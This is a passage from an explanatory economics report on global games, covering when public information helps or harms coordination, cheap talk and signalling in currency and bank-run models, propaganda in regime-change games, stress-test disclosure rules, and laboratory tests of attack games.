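Now suppose each unit of shock changes the return by 0.05, and the state falls from 1 to 0.4. If it falls in twelve steps of 0.05, an equilibrium with about 97% of people investing still exists after the last step, because each player can believe that the others are doing a little better than she is and will keep investing. If the state falls to 0.4 all at once, the only equilibrium has about 17% investing. The project is equally good in both cases, but after the sudden fall, players can no longer count on the others doing better than they are.

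A slow decline can also end investment, but only once the state gets bad enough. In this example, a player whose return is below about 0.29 stays out however gradually it fell. Between 0.29 and ½, the speed of the fall can determine whether the player invests. Large good shocks can restart investment in the same way. Morris and Yildiz open with Mario Draghi's 2012 promise, as head of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Many commentators credit that speech with such a recovery.

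The result depends on the common shock having fat tails. If the shock is normal, the larger a player's fall, the more certain she is that the others are better off, so she can still expect them to invest. Morris and Yildiz argue that fat tails are natural when people are unsure how the economy works. For example, even if the common shock is normal, people who don't know its variance may have fat-tailed beliefs about it. Such beliefs seem more plausible for a new policy or an unfamiliar kind of crisis than for routine news.

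### What an analyst can still predict

When there are several equilibria, the lowest and highest cutoffs still limit what people can reasonably do. Yildiz's lecture slides state the general theorem that, in games like these, every strategy that survives iterated elimination lies between the two extreme equilibria. In the example with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, anyone with an estimate above 0.95 invests and anyone with an estimate below 0.05 stays out, whatever they believe about the others.

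Better public news lowers both limits. If the public signal rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the highest cutoff for the estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the lowest from 0.05 to 0.03. People are then willing to invest at lower estimates in both extreme equilibria. But fewer people might still invest if they simultaneously switch from the equilibrium with the lowest cutoff to the one with the highest.

Morris and Shin note that when the public signal is precise enough (that is, when τ is small enough), a player can justify either action whenever both the public signal and her own estimate are between 0 and 1. But if the public signal is 1 or higher, she invests whenever her estimate is above 0, and if it is 0 or lower, she stays out whenever her estimate is below 1.

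It is also hard to know which case applies. Rey pointed out that this depends on how precise public and private information actually are, and that economists have no good way to measure either. It isn't even clear what a private signal represents. It might be inside information or a difference in temperament between two traders who read the same newspaper.

Finding that crises happen mostly when conditions are bad is not enough to tell the theories apart either. Theories with multiple equilibria also predict this, since they rule out attacks on the strongest currencies and make attacks on the weakest certain. Rey suggested looking instead at what happens when scattered information becomes public, for instance when someone starts to publish a survey of currency traders or opens a futures market.

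## Can more public information do harm?

Publishing a survey of currency traders would give every trader more information, but it could also make their decisions worse. Morris and Shin showed in 2002 that public information can have this effect. They used the beauty contest, which has only one equilibrium, so the harm does not come from a crowd switching between equilibria.

### How a better signal can make people less accurate

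Traders in the beauty contest put a weight of r on matching each other's quotes and 1 − r on being close to the truth. Morris and Shin treat the matching part as a race in which one trader's gain is another's loss. Society gains nothing from agreement, so they measure harm by the average squared distance between the quotes and the truth. Given the weights that traders use in equilibrium, this is

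loss = (α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

where α is the public precision and β the private one. Better private signals always reduce the loss. A slightly better public signal increases it if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

When r is 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.125. With β = 1, the losses are:

| Public precision, α | Weight on the public signal | Loss | Loss if traders weighed signals by precision alone |
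|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In the third row, the variance of the public error is eight times that of a private error, yet traders give the public signal a third of the weight. The public error then accounts for two-thirds of the loss. Making a poor public signal more accurate also makes traders rely on it more, and below α = 0.125 the added reliance increases the loss by more than the added accuracy reduces it.

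A government that can't get α above 0.5 in this example would do best to publish nothing. If it can, it should publish the most precise signal possible. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began reporting its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because of concern that noise in the monthly figures was making markets too volatile.

The case against publishing is stronger if the government cares only about the average quote, in which private errors tend to cancel out. If a hundred traders have private signals as precise as the public one, the average quote is most accurate when they give the public signal only about 1% of the weight. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic, because people's private errors usually have some common source.

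### Svensson's objection

Svensson (2006) accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion, in a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of ⅛, at r = 0.75. A small improvement in the public signal can therefore do harm only if that signal's error variance is more than eight times that of an individual's own signal. If r is ⅝ or ⅞, it must be more than 10⅔ times as large, and if r is ½ or less, an improvement never does harm.

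Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any private trader does, and Svensson cites research by Christina and David Romer that found the Federal Reserve's forecasts more accurate than private ones. He therefore considers it cautious to assume that public and private signals are equally precise. The relevant comparison is with what one person knows, so it doesn't matter that the whole market may know more than the central bank.

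Svensson also compared having a public signal with having none. The public signal reduces the loss if α is greater than β(2r − 1), which is always less than β. At equal precision, public information is therefore better than none for every r. In the example, it reduces the loss from 1.00 to 0.68. No central bank can eliminate public information, so the realistic choice is whether to provide more. The public may already have enough information that any improvement would help.

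### When everyone shares the same mistake

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, but pointed out that the public signal may still have to be quite precise if people care a great deal about matching each other. At r = 0.95, it has to be at least 90% as precise as a private signal to be better than no public signal. They also questioned the original model's assumption that all errors are independent, which is a poor description of a market in which a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold.

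Their example has two people, with r = 0.5. Each person's private signal contains half of a shared error, z, plus an error of their own. The central bank can obtain two readings of the state, one distorted by ω times z and the other by an unrelated error. It can publish its best estimate from both readings, or only the reading that is free of z.

When ω = 1, the best estimate is twice as precise as the independent reading, but publishing it leads to a larger loss: about 0.39, compared with 0.35 for publishing the independent reading alone. This is because the best estimate repeats part of a mistake that people are already making, which the independent reading helps to correct.

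Svensson had answered a draft of this example in a footnote. He thought ω = ½ was more sensible, because a central bank that averaged many people's private signals would have half of z. At that value, the loss from publishing the best estimate is only 0.20. Publishing the independent reading is better only when ω is above about 0.81. Publishing nothing gives a loss of 0.50, which is worse than either policy at any ω. The example is therefore a good reason for a central bank to seek evidence that the market lacks, but not a reason to withhold what it knows.

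### What is agreement worth?

The beauty contest assumes that society gains nothing when people match each other. Angeletos and Pavan worked out what happens without this assumption. They imagine a planner who can tell people how to use their own information but can't pass it from one person to another. The planner would want people to act as if they put some weight r* on matching others, where

r* = 1 − (social cost of volatility)/(social cost of dispersion)

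Volatility here means that errors move the average action, and dispersion means that individual actions vary around it. People rely too much on the public signal if r is greater than r*, and too little if it is smaller. In the beauty contest, volatility and dispersion are equally harmful, so r* is 0 and any desire to match others is excessive.

Investment with spillovers is different. Suppose each unit of investment returns (1 − a)θ + aK, where K is average investment and a is between 0 and ½. Investors then want to match each other with a weight of a, but r* is 2a, because each investor ignores how much her investment raises the others' returns. If a = 0.3 and the signals are equally precise, investors give the public signal 59% of the weight when they should give it 71%. Errors in the public signal still make investment more volatile than it would be if investors ignored each other, but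 a more precise public signal always makes them better off.

In some models of firms that set prices, r* is greater than r for another reason: differences between firms' prices themselves harm society. Angeletos and Pavan use this to explain why Hellwig and others found that public information helps in such models.

Information can also do harm when people would make the wrong choice even if they knew everything. Suppose θ₂ is part of the private return on an investment, but average investment K imposes a cost of λθ₂K on everyone. If investors know θ₂ and nothing else affects the return, each invests θ₂, and society's net gain is (½ − λ)θ₂². When λ is above ½, this is a loss, and people would be better off not knowing θ₂. The loss is the same whether they learn θ₂ publicly or privately.

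Bank runs and joint investments are all-or-nothing decisions, so these formulas don't apply to them directly. But the benefit of acting together is real there too, and an error in the public signal can help or hurt depending on its direction, so the distance between people's actions and the truth is a poor measure of harm. In the earlier investment example with θ = ½ and very precise private signals, public signals of ⅔ and ⅓ are wrong by the same amount, but the first leads almost everyone to invest and get ½, while the second leaves almost everyone with 0. A report that is slightly too optimistic might prevent a panic at a sound bank, and one that is slightly too gloomy might start it, which gives a speaker a motive to shade the truth.

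### When a few people set the tone

Murayama counts the benefit of matching others as a real gain and still finds that public information can do harm. This can happen when a small, tightly connected group overreacts and many other people want to match that group. Public information never does harm if everyone has equally strong reasons to coordinate.

Suppose that, in his example of Ann, Bob and Carol, private signals are nine times as precise as the public one, Bob and Carol put a weight of 0.95 on matching each other, and Ann puts 0.3 on matching Bob. Bob and Carol then give 69% of their weight to the public signal, even though it is much worse than their own. Ann gives it 29%, because she has to choose between following Bob's errors and failing to match him. If private errors have a variance of 1, her total loss, including the loss from failing to match Bob, rises from 1.30 to 1.49 when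 the public signal becomes available.

Bob and Carol gain more than Ann loses. But if twenty people followed Bob as Ann does, the group as a whole would be worse off. Murayama suggests that this structure may exist in markets where a few dealers trade heavily with each other and many smaller dealers trade with them.

### Telling only part of the audience

Instead of blurring or withholding a public signal, a central bank could give it to fewer people. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, propose this for the beauty contest. Those who hear the announcement can improve their estimates, but they rely on it less because they know that some of the others have not heard it. The best share of people to inform is

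P* = (α + β)/(3rβ)

or everyone, if the formula gives more than 1. When r = 0.75, P* is 50% if the public signal is an eighth as precise as a private one, and 89% if they are equally precise. With β = 1, the average losses are:

| Share who hear the announcement | Loss when α = 0.125 | Loss when α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 89% | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.68 |

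If the central bank informs the best share of people, a more precise announcement always helps. The bank should inform everyone when r is below ⅓ or when the public signal is at least twice as precise as a private one. At equal precision, leaving out the remaining 11% of people hardly changes the loss, so the proposal matters mainly when the public signal is poor, which Svensson thought unlikely.

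Cornand and Heinemann suggest that a central bank could limit the audience by giving the news to a few journalists, leaving a speech unbroadcast or putting the information deep inside a website. They acknowledge that listeners may pass it on and that prices may reveal it. But they argue that someone who has heard the news often does better by keeping it to herself, because she profits from predicting the market better than others do. They also argue that news spread by word of mouth is less likely to become common knowledge, since nobody knows who has heard it yet. The proposal suits a trading floor better than a bank in trouble, where the depositors who heard first would also be the first to withdraw their money.

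### Why gather information that nobody uses?

So far, this report has treated the precision of private signals as fixed. Morris and Shin end their 2002 paper with the concern that it might fall. If people give their own information little weight, they gain little from having it, so they have less reason to pay for research. *Central bank transparency and the crowding out of private information* applies this concern to monetary policy. Free public information may discourage traders from doing their own research, and markets may then become worse at predicting what the central bank will do.

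Central banks also learn from market prices. Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply to Svensson, compare a central bank that looks to prices for guidance to someone holding up a mirror. The more the bank shapes what traders believe, the more prices just reflect its own views. This can happen even if the bank is much better informed than any individual trader, so Svensson's numbers don't rule it out.

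Some arguments favor more public information. Doing less research saves people time and money. And Avdjiev, McGuire and Tarashev (2012), in *The Social Value of Policy Signals*, find that the 2002 result disappears when everyone trades in one market and can see the price. In their model, an official signal can push prices away from the asset's true value only if public information is poor and few people trade for reasons unrelated to that value. These conditions can't both hold, because when few people trade for such reasons, the price reveals most of what traders know, which makes public information good. But they take each trader's private signal as given, so their result doesn't settle whether traders would stop gathering information.

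### A central bank that decided to say less

*Reputation for Confidence* (Gáti and Handlan, 2025) offers another reason for vagueness. In its model, the public may misjudge how sure a central bank is of its own forecast, and so read too much or too little into its announcements. The bank is therefore deliberately imprecise, but it speaks more precisely when it is more confident or when the public thinks it is less confident. Gáti and Handlan compared the model with internal Federal Reserve documents and newspaper text. The Fed's communication mostly fitted the model, but it responded less to the Fed's reputation than the model predicts.

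In June 2026, under its new chair, Kevin Warsh, the Fed cut the statement on its interest-rate decision to 132 words, from 341 in April, and removed all hints about its next moves (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Warsh's reasoning is close to the mirror argument. If markets rely on the Fed's guidance and the Fed relies on market prices, he said in remarks quoted by Banking Dive, "we are all more likely to be blinded to new developments".

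The 2002 welfare result gives Warsh's policy little support. Morris and Shin thought that a central bank knows its own intentions very well, and guidance about interest rates is mostly about those intentions. The case for the policy depends instead on whether traders do more of their own research when the Fed tells them less, and whether the Fed can then learn more from prices.

The expected drawback is volatility. Rugaber quotes George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, as saying that guidance had kept markets calmer and borrowing cheaper, and that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without it. On the day of the shorter statement, the S&P 500 share index fell 1.2% and the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.43% to 4.49%, though the yield fell back the next day. These moves can't show whether the policy works, because traders were reacting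 to the Fed's decision and Warsh's remarks as well as the missing guidance. A better test would be whether prices became a better predictor of changes in the economy than they were when the Fed said more.

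## What changes when the speaker wants a particular outcome?

The public signals in the models so far contained errors but no bias. Many real announcements come from someone who wants the audience to act in a particular way. A finance minister wants speculators not to attack the currency, and a bank manager wants depositors to keep their money in the bank. Listeners who know this also have to consider why the speaker chose to speak.

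### When talk is free

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and doesn't bind the speaker. To show when people can believe it, Morris and Shin add a small payoff δ to the investment game, following work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris. A player gets δ whenever the other player invests, whatever she does herself:

| One player's payoff | The other invests | The other stays out |
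|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ + δ | θ − 1 |
| Stay out | δ | 0 |

A player's own investment doesn't affect δ, so δ doesn't change her choice, and without talk the cutoff is still ½ when the noise is very small. In the version with talk, both players announce their private signals before they choose.

Suppose δ is −0.1, perhaps because the other player's investment brings competition. A player who plans to stay out then wants the other to stay out too, so she has no reason to make the project sound better than it is. In one equilibrium, both players tell the truth and invest whenever their combined estimate of θ is above 0.1, which is exactly when investing together benefits them.

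If δ is 0.1 instead, players are no longer fully honest, because even a player with a signal of −0.5, who will stay out herself, would claim to have seen a high one. What they say may still be partly informative.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, give an example in which the speaker's stake in the outcome makes its message completely uninformative. Two firms consider buying new software that earns each of them 100, but only if both buy it. Firm 2's cost is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with 80% probability and 110 otherwise, and only firm 1 knows which. Without talk, firm 2 expects to lose at least 10 by buying, so neither firm buys.

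Suppose that each firm loses 1 if the other buys. Firm 1 can truthfully announce its cost. If the cost is 90, both firms buy and earn 9 each. If it is 110, firm 1 admits this, because it would lose 1 by misleading firm 2 into buying. But if each firm instead gains 1 when the other buys, a firm 1 with a cost of 110 would claim that its cost was 90. Firm 2 can't trust the claim, so neither firm buys, even though buying together would now earn each low-cost firm 11 instead of 9.

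The example relates to an older disagreement about promises. Joseph Farrell argued that a promise to invest is credible if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. Robert Aumann objected that a speaker who wants the listener to invest either way would make the same promise even if she planned not to invest. Baliga and Morris prove a version of Aumann's point for one speaker with private information and a listener choosing between two actions. If the speaker always prefers the same action from the listener, she will send whichever message makes that action most likely, so no message can influence the listener. They acknowledge that when everyone knows the payoffs, Gary Charness's experiments fit Farrell's view better.

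Aumann's worry applies to bank depositors. Each wants the others to leave their money in, whether or not she plans to withdraw her own, so her promise to stay is weak evidence that she will. A manager's assurance that the bank is sound is also weak evidence, since the manager of a failing bank would say the same thing.

However, the negative result is fragile. In another of Baliga and Morris's examples, two firms each have a cost of 10, 90 or 110, and both send a message. Firms with a cost of 90 identify themselves, and the rest send a different message. If the two messages match, every firm with a cost below 110 buys. A firm with a cost of 90 is willing to buy only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will too. It can be certain of this when both firms identify themselves, but if it lied and the messages matched, its partner would buy only 75% of the time. It therefore tells the truth,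 even though every firm still wants the other to buy.

### When defending a peg reveals something

A costly action can be more convincing than words because some speakers can't bear the cost or don't need to act. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan add such an action to a regime-change game in *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006). A policymaker knows the strength of the currency peg, θ, and can make attacking it more expensive, for example by raising interest rates, before traders decide whether to attack.

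In the simple peg, raising the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, but only because traders learned nothing about θ from the increase. Here, traders who see the increase can work out what kind of policymaker would find it worthwhile.

In the model, keeping the peg is worth θ to the policymaker, minus the share of traders who attack. Suppose the increase costs her 0.3. If θ is below 0.3, the peg isn't worth saving at that price. If θ is high, the attack is too small to be worth preventing. An increase therefore shows that the peg is of middling strength, and traders can coordinate on more than one response to this news. With normal errors and σ = 0.1, two of the equilibria are:

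| State θ | If traders ignore an increase | If traders hold back after an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | No increase, peg falls | No increase, peg falls |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | No increase, peg falls | Increase, nobody attacks, peg survives |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | No increase, peg falls | No increase, peg survives a limited attack |
| Above 0.8 | No increase, peg survives | No increase, peg survives |

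Both columns are self-consistent. If traders ignore the increase, no policymaker has a reason to make it. If traders hold back when they see it, a policymaker in the middle range finds it worthwhile, and each trader is right to hold back because nobody else is attacking. The second equilibrium also protects pegs between 0.5 and 0.8, where the policymaker does nothing. Traders who see no increase know that the peg is either weak or fairly strong, so those with reasonably high private signals conclude that it is strong. As a result, traders who see no increase attack only on signals below about 0.44, compared with 0.88 in the first equilibrium.

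Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap. A policymaker with a peg of 0.4 could save it if traders held back in response to a rate increase, but she can't make them respond that way by raising rates. The size of the necessary increase also depends on expectations. There is an equilibrium for every increase that costs the policymaker no more than 0.8. If traders respond only to an increase that costs 0.5, a policymaker with a peg of 0.4 will not raise rates that far, and a smaller increase would achieve nothing.

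The trap can also affect strong policymakers. When errors are normally distributed, there is another equilibrium in which every policymaker with θ above 0.3 raises the rate, because all traders would attack if she didn't. Even a policymaker with θ = 5 raises it, since doing so lowers her payoff by 0.3, while an attack by everyone would lower it by 1.

These results require many traders and a policy that can reveal what the policymaker knows. If she had to set the rate before she learned θ, an increase would reveal nothing, and there would be only one equilibrium. There would also be only one equilibrium, when noise is very small, if a single trader controlled all the selling power. He would know that he could break the peg whenever θ was below 1, and no rate increase would stop him. With many traders, there can still be multiple equilibria even if each trader observes the policy with private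 noise. The policy also doesn't need to affect traders' payoffs, so a policymaker could have the same effect by visibly wasting money.

Some predictions hold despite the multiple equilibria. *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's paper, found that devaluation becomes less likely as the economy gets stronger, and that costly defences occur only in a small range of intermediate states. This range shrinks as traders become better informed. In the example, it runs from 0.3 to 0.5 when σ is 0.1, but only from 0.3 to 0.32 when σ is 0.01. The later paper's equilibrium in which every strong policymaker mounts a costly defence is an exception.

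### Why a reassurance can raise alarm

In the second equilibrium, a trader whose private signal is 0.6 learns from a rate increase that the peg's strength is at most 0.5. The peg is weaker than her signal suggested, but it is also more likely to survive, because she knows that nobody will attack. The increase calms the market only if traders expect one another to respond calmly.

Traders could also expect the opposite. Angeletos and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which traders attack whenever they see the rate rise, even if their signals would otherwise have kept them out, so no policymaker raises it. This equilibrium depends on traders assuming the worst about an increase that nobody expected, and the paper's main results rest on less extreme beliefs. So a defence can cause panic in this theory, but the theory does not predict that it will.

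A statement can reveal weakness in a similar way if sound institutions seldom make one. Suppose 10% of banks are in trouble, and half of those publicly deny it, as do 5% of sound banks. A depositor who knows only these rates and hears a denial should raise her estimate of the chance of trouble from 10% to about 53%. Because the denial is public, she also knows that other depositors have heard it and can make the same calculation. A statement that every bank had to publish on the same day would not have this effect, because issuing it would reveal nothing about a particular bank.

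Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, asks which policymakers lose when the market expects a stronger intervention. His model is a version of Angeletos and colleagues' in which private errors are equally likely to take any value between −σ and σ, and the cost of intervening grows with the square of the intervention's size. Policymakers who intervene always lose when the market expects more, because they have to make a larger and more costly intervention.

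The effect on stronger policymakers, who don't intervene, depends on the noise. A higher standard means that more weak policymakers do nothing, which makes inaction look worse. If private signals are noisy enough, more strong policymakers also do nothing, which can outweigh the first effect and reduce attacks on them. For attacks to fall, σ must exceed (1 − t)/(2t), where t is the initial cost of attacking. At t = 0.2 this threshold is 2, twice the width of the range in which the outcome depends on the traders. A higher standard therefore seems unlikely to help anyone unless attacks are already expensive.

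Lukyanov interprets the losses of weaker policymakers partly as a "signal of fear" that invites attacks. His formal result doesn't show this, because in the equilibrium he studies, nobody attacks after an intervention. The policymakers who intervene lose only because the intervention costs more.

### Distorting what people see

A government can also try to change people's private signals without their noticing. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that citizens can overthrow if enough of them join an uprising. The regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is. The citizens are rational and know that it has a reason to do this.

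To see how propaganda can still work, take a simple version in which each citizen's signal is θ plus the regime's distortion plus a private error. The payoffs from joining the uprising are the same as those from attacking the simple peg. For every unit by which it shifts the signals, the regime pays 1. The threshold below which it falls is then:

| Private error, σ | Without distortion | With distortion |
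|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

When σ is 0.1, citizens join the uprising if their signals are below about 0.49. Every regime with a strength between 0.35 and 0.65 distorts the signals until they centre on 0.65. Weaker regimes give up because they would lose more by distorting the signals than they would gain by surviving. A regime with a strength of 0.4 loses 0.25 by distorting the signals, and fewer than 5% of citizens join. If it sent honest signals and citizens kept the same cutoff, about 80% would join and it would fall.

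Citizens know all this but can't simply subtract the distortion, because it could be anything from 0 to about 0.3, depending on the strength they are trying to estimate. In *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes*, Edmond (2007) likewise concludes that even rational citizens may misjudge the amount of manipulation.

The table also shows why better-informed citizens can make a regime safer. When private errors are small, most signals lie close together, and a small distortion can lift almost all of them above the cutoff. When σ is 0.5, the signals are so spread out that the regime loses more than it gains by distorting them.

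In the 2011 working paper, Edmond finds that increasing the quantity of information can help the regime survive, while increasing its reliability can hurt the regime. In the simple version, quantity corresponds to the precision of private signals, 1/σ², and reliability to the cost of distorting them. The threshold depends only on this cost multiplied by σ, so doubling the cost cancels the effect of quadrupling the precision. This fits the working paper's finding that a given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same increase in quantity. Edmond concludes that the regime becomes less likely to survive if new media raise both by the same percentage.

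In Edmond's model, only the regime distorts citizens' signals. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds an opposition leader who distorts them in the other direction. Both speakers know the regime's strength, but neither knows how many committed partisans will attack regardless of their signals. Unlike Edmond's citizens, the citizens in this model take their signals at face value.

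Neither side spends anything when the regime is so weak or so strong that persuasion can't change the outcome. In between, both spend more when citizens' signals are more precise. The opposition also spends more when it gains more from the regime's fall or can influence people with less spending. The paper's abstract adds that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda. But in the one case the paper fully solves, where attacking costs half of what success is worth, the two sides distort the signals by the same positive amount. The distortions cancel out, so citizens' signals are unbiased on average even though both sides spend. The assumption that citizens never discount what they hear probably exaggerates the power of both messages, as Lukyanov and Makhmudova acknowledge.

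### A defence that nobody sees

Edmond's model has a unique equilibrium, while the model of visible interest-rate increases has many. In *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026) show that intervention can bring back multiple equilibria even when traders cannot see it.

In one model, a large investor wants a peg to survive and can pay to absorb a fixed amount of selling. He decides at the same time as the small traders, who never see what he does. He pays only if his private signal is in a middle range, where his money is likely to decide the outcome. If the signal is lower, he expects the peg to fall anyway, and if the signal is higher, he expects the peg to survive without him.

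This can make more than one level of confidence self-fulfilling. If small traders expect him to defend the peg often, they attack only on very low signals. That widens the range of states in which his money decides whether the peg survives, so he does defend it often. If they expect no defence, they also attack on somewhat higher signals, the range narrows, and the defence is no longer worth its cost to him.

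Lukyanov and Yosifov use computer-checked bounds to prove that one numerical example has exactly three equilibria of the usual cutoff kind. The investor can absorb selling by 80% of the small traders, at a cost of 71% of what the peg's survival is worth to him. Small traders attack on signals below −0.94 in the first equilibrium, −0.56 in the second and −0.41 in the third, and the investor is active only in the first two. If his cost were above about 93% of what survival is worth to him, he would never act, and there would be only one equilibrium.

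The example is meant to show that this is possible and is not fitted to any real currency. An attack in it costs almost 92% of what success is worth, so even without a defender the peg would fall only in states below about 0.08. Still, the example shows that an analyst can't assume a unique outcome just because a defender has kept quiet.

### Committing to a rule in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors began publishing the results of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. A supervisor usually wants to prevent runs, so depositors have reason to doubt her reassurances. She can prevent more runs if she commits, before she learns the results, to a rule about what she will disclose.

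Suppose a bank falls if the share of depositors who run is at least θ. As with the simple peg, a depositor runs if she thinks the chance of failure is above 20%, and without a test the bank falls whenever θ is below 0.8. The supervisor promises to pass every bank above a certain mark and fail every other bank. The lowest marks at which a pass rules out a run are:

| Private error, σ | Lowest mark that rules out a run |
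|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 |

If σ = 0.1 and depositors fear that any bank below 0.75 will fall, then without a test, a depositor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff puts the chance of failure at 25% and is willing to run. After a pass, she can rule out every state below 0.67, and her estimate drops to about 19%, so she stays. By the same reasoning, she would stay whatever other threshold depositors feared. In the worst case, a bank that fails the test suffers a run, but it would have fallen without the test too. The rule therefore saves the banks between 0.67 and 0.8 and causes no additional failures. It saves fewer when private signals are precise, because depositors then rely less on the result.

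A more detailed report could make things worse. If the supervisor published each bank's exact strength, everyone would know that a bank with a strength of 0.9 falls if 90% of its depositors run, and both equilibria would return. A simple pass leaves depositors unsure whether the bank's strength is 0.7 or high enough to survive any run.

Itay Goldstein and Chong Huang (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, study a related rule under which a government commits to abandoning a regime whenever the regime's strength is below a cutoff, so survival has the same effect as a pass. Nicolas Inostroza and Alessandro Pavan (2018), in *Persuasion in Global Games with Application to Stress Testing*, let the supervisor choose from a much wider range of disclosure rules and assume that depositors will always coordinate on the response she likes least. In their model, the best rule leads all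 depositors to do the same thing but leaves them with different views of the bank's strength. Under certain conditions, that rule is a simple pass or fail.

The commitment matters because the supervisor will want to break her promise. If she finds a bank's strength is 0.6, failing it will start a run, while passing it might save it. But depositors know she is tempted. If σ is 0.1 and they believe she actually passes every bank above 0.5, a run becomes possible on any passing bank with a strength up to almost 0.8, including those that met the original mark.

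## Do people in laboratory experiments behave as the models predict?

The models assume that people can work out what others will infer from the news and do in response. Economists have tested this by paying students to play the same games on computers. The experimenter sets the precision of every signal, which nobody can measure in a real market.

Nagel, Cabrales and Armenter (2002), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, built a game with noisy signals in which iterated elimination leaves one strategy, whose outcome matches the risk-dominant one on average. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, made a more direct comparison by having some groups play an attack game with private signals and others play it with the state shown to everyone.

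### An attack game with fifteen players

Frank Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, describe the experiment. Each of the 29 sessions, held in Frankfurt and Barcelona, had 15 students. For each decision, the computer drew a state between 10 and 90, and each student chose either to take a safe payment or to attack. The safe payment was 20 in one half of a standard session and 50 in the other. An attack paid the value of the state if enough students joined it, and nothing otherwise. In most sessions, an attack needed nine students to succeed at a state of 44 and five at a state of 60.

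A higher state therefore makes attacking more attractive, as with investing in the investment game, and a lower cutoff means more attacks. In 14 sessions all students saw the exact state, while in the other 15 each student saw only a private signal within 10 of the true value. Most sessions had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and after each round the students learned the true states and how many people had attacked.

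When everyone sees the state, the theory allows many outcomes. With a safe payment of 20 and the usual number of attackers needed, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria at any state between 20 and 76. Students would earn the most if they all attacked whenever the state was above the safe payment. With private signals, the theory has only one equilibrium.

| Safe payment | Attackers needed | Cutoff with the highest payoff | Predicted cutoff with private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, state in full view |
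|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fewer | 20 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 26.7 |
| 20 | More | 20 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| 50 | Fewer | 50 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| 50 | More | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 |

(The summary in the slides gives 54.0 instead of 57.0 in the last row, but the ten session results listed in the same slides average 57.0.)

Some of the results support the theory. More than 90% of students followed a threshold strategy. Their cutoffs rose when the safe payment was higher or an attack needed more people, which fits the models' conclusion that transaction costs and capital controls protect a peg. With private signals, the average cutoff almost exactly matched the prediction in one case but was up to 9 points below it in the others.

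The results give less support to the idea that common knowledge makes crises unpredictable. Students who saw the exact state used cutoffs just as often as those with private signals, and their groups' cutoffs varied no more from session to session. In both kinds of session, the conditions the experimenters controlled explained 87% of the variation in average cutoffs. The main difference was that cutoffs were about 3.6 points lower when students saw the exact state. Public information therefore made attacks somewhat more common, which helped the attackers but would have hurt a central bank.

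Heinemann suggests that thresholds appear even with common information because other strategies do badly when players are unsure about each other. Players who all see the state can still be unsure what the others will do. The students were less unsure than players with the Laplacian belief would be, though. When everyone could see the state, their cutoffs were close to the best ones for someone who thinks each of the others will attack with a probability of two-thirds.

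More practice did not bring the students to equilibrium. In two sessions with private signals that lasted 40 rounds, the cutoffs were about 56 and 60, below the predicted 66. Attacking more readily than predicted made all of them better off, so they had little reason to stop. But they became more cautious when one decision from each half of the session paid a euro per point. When the state was public and the safe payment was 20, the cutoff was then about 47, compared with 38 in the ordinary sessions. This result comes from a single session, but it suggests that people may be bolder at ordinary laboratory stakes than they would be with larger sums at risk.

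### What happens when private signals become more precise

The unique equilibrium comes from small doubts, so changing the size of those doubts should move the cutoff predictably. Szkup and Trevino tested this in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* with 202 students at New York University, who played in pairs for 50 rounds. Each player chose between a safe action, which paid 0, and a risky action, which cost 18 and paid the value of the state if it succeeded. For states between 0 and 100, the risky action succeeded only if both players chose it.

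With very precise signals, the predicted cutoff is close to 36, where the risky action becomes risk-dominant. With noisier signals, players should rely more on what they both know about the states in general. The states averaged 50, well above the cost of acting, so noise should make players act more readily. The students did not behave this way:

| Typical error in private signals | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed cutoff when students also stated their beliefs |
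|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several possible | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

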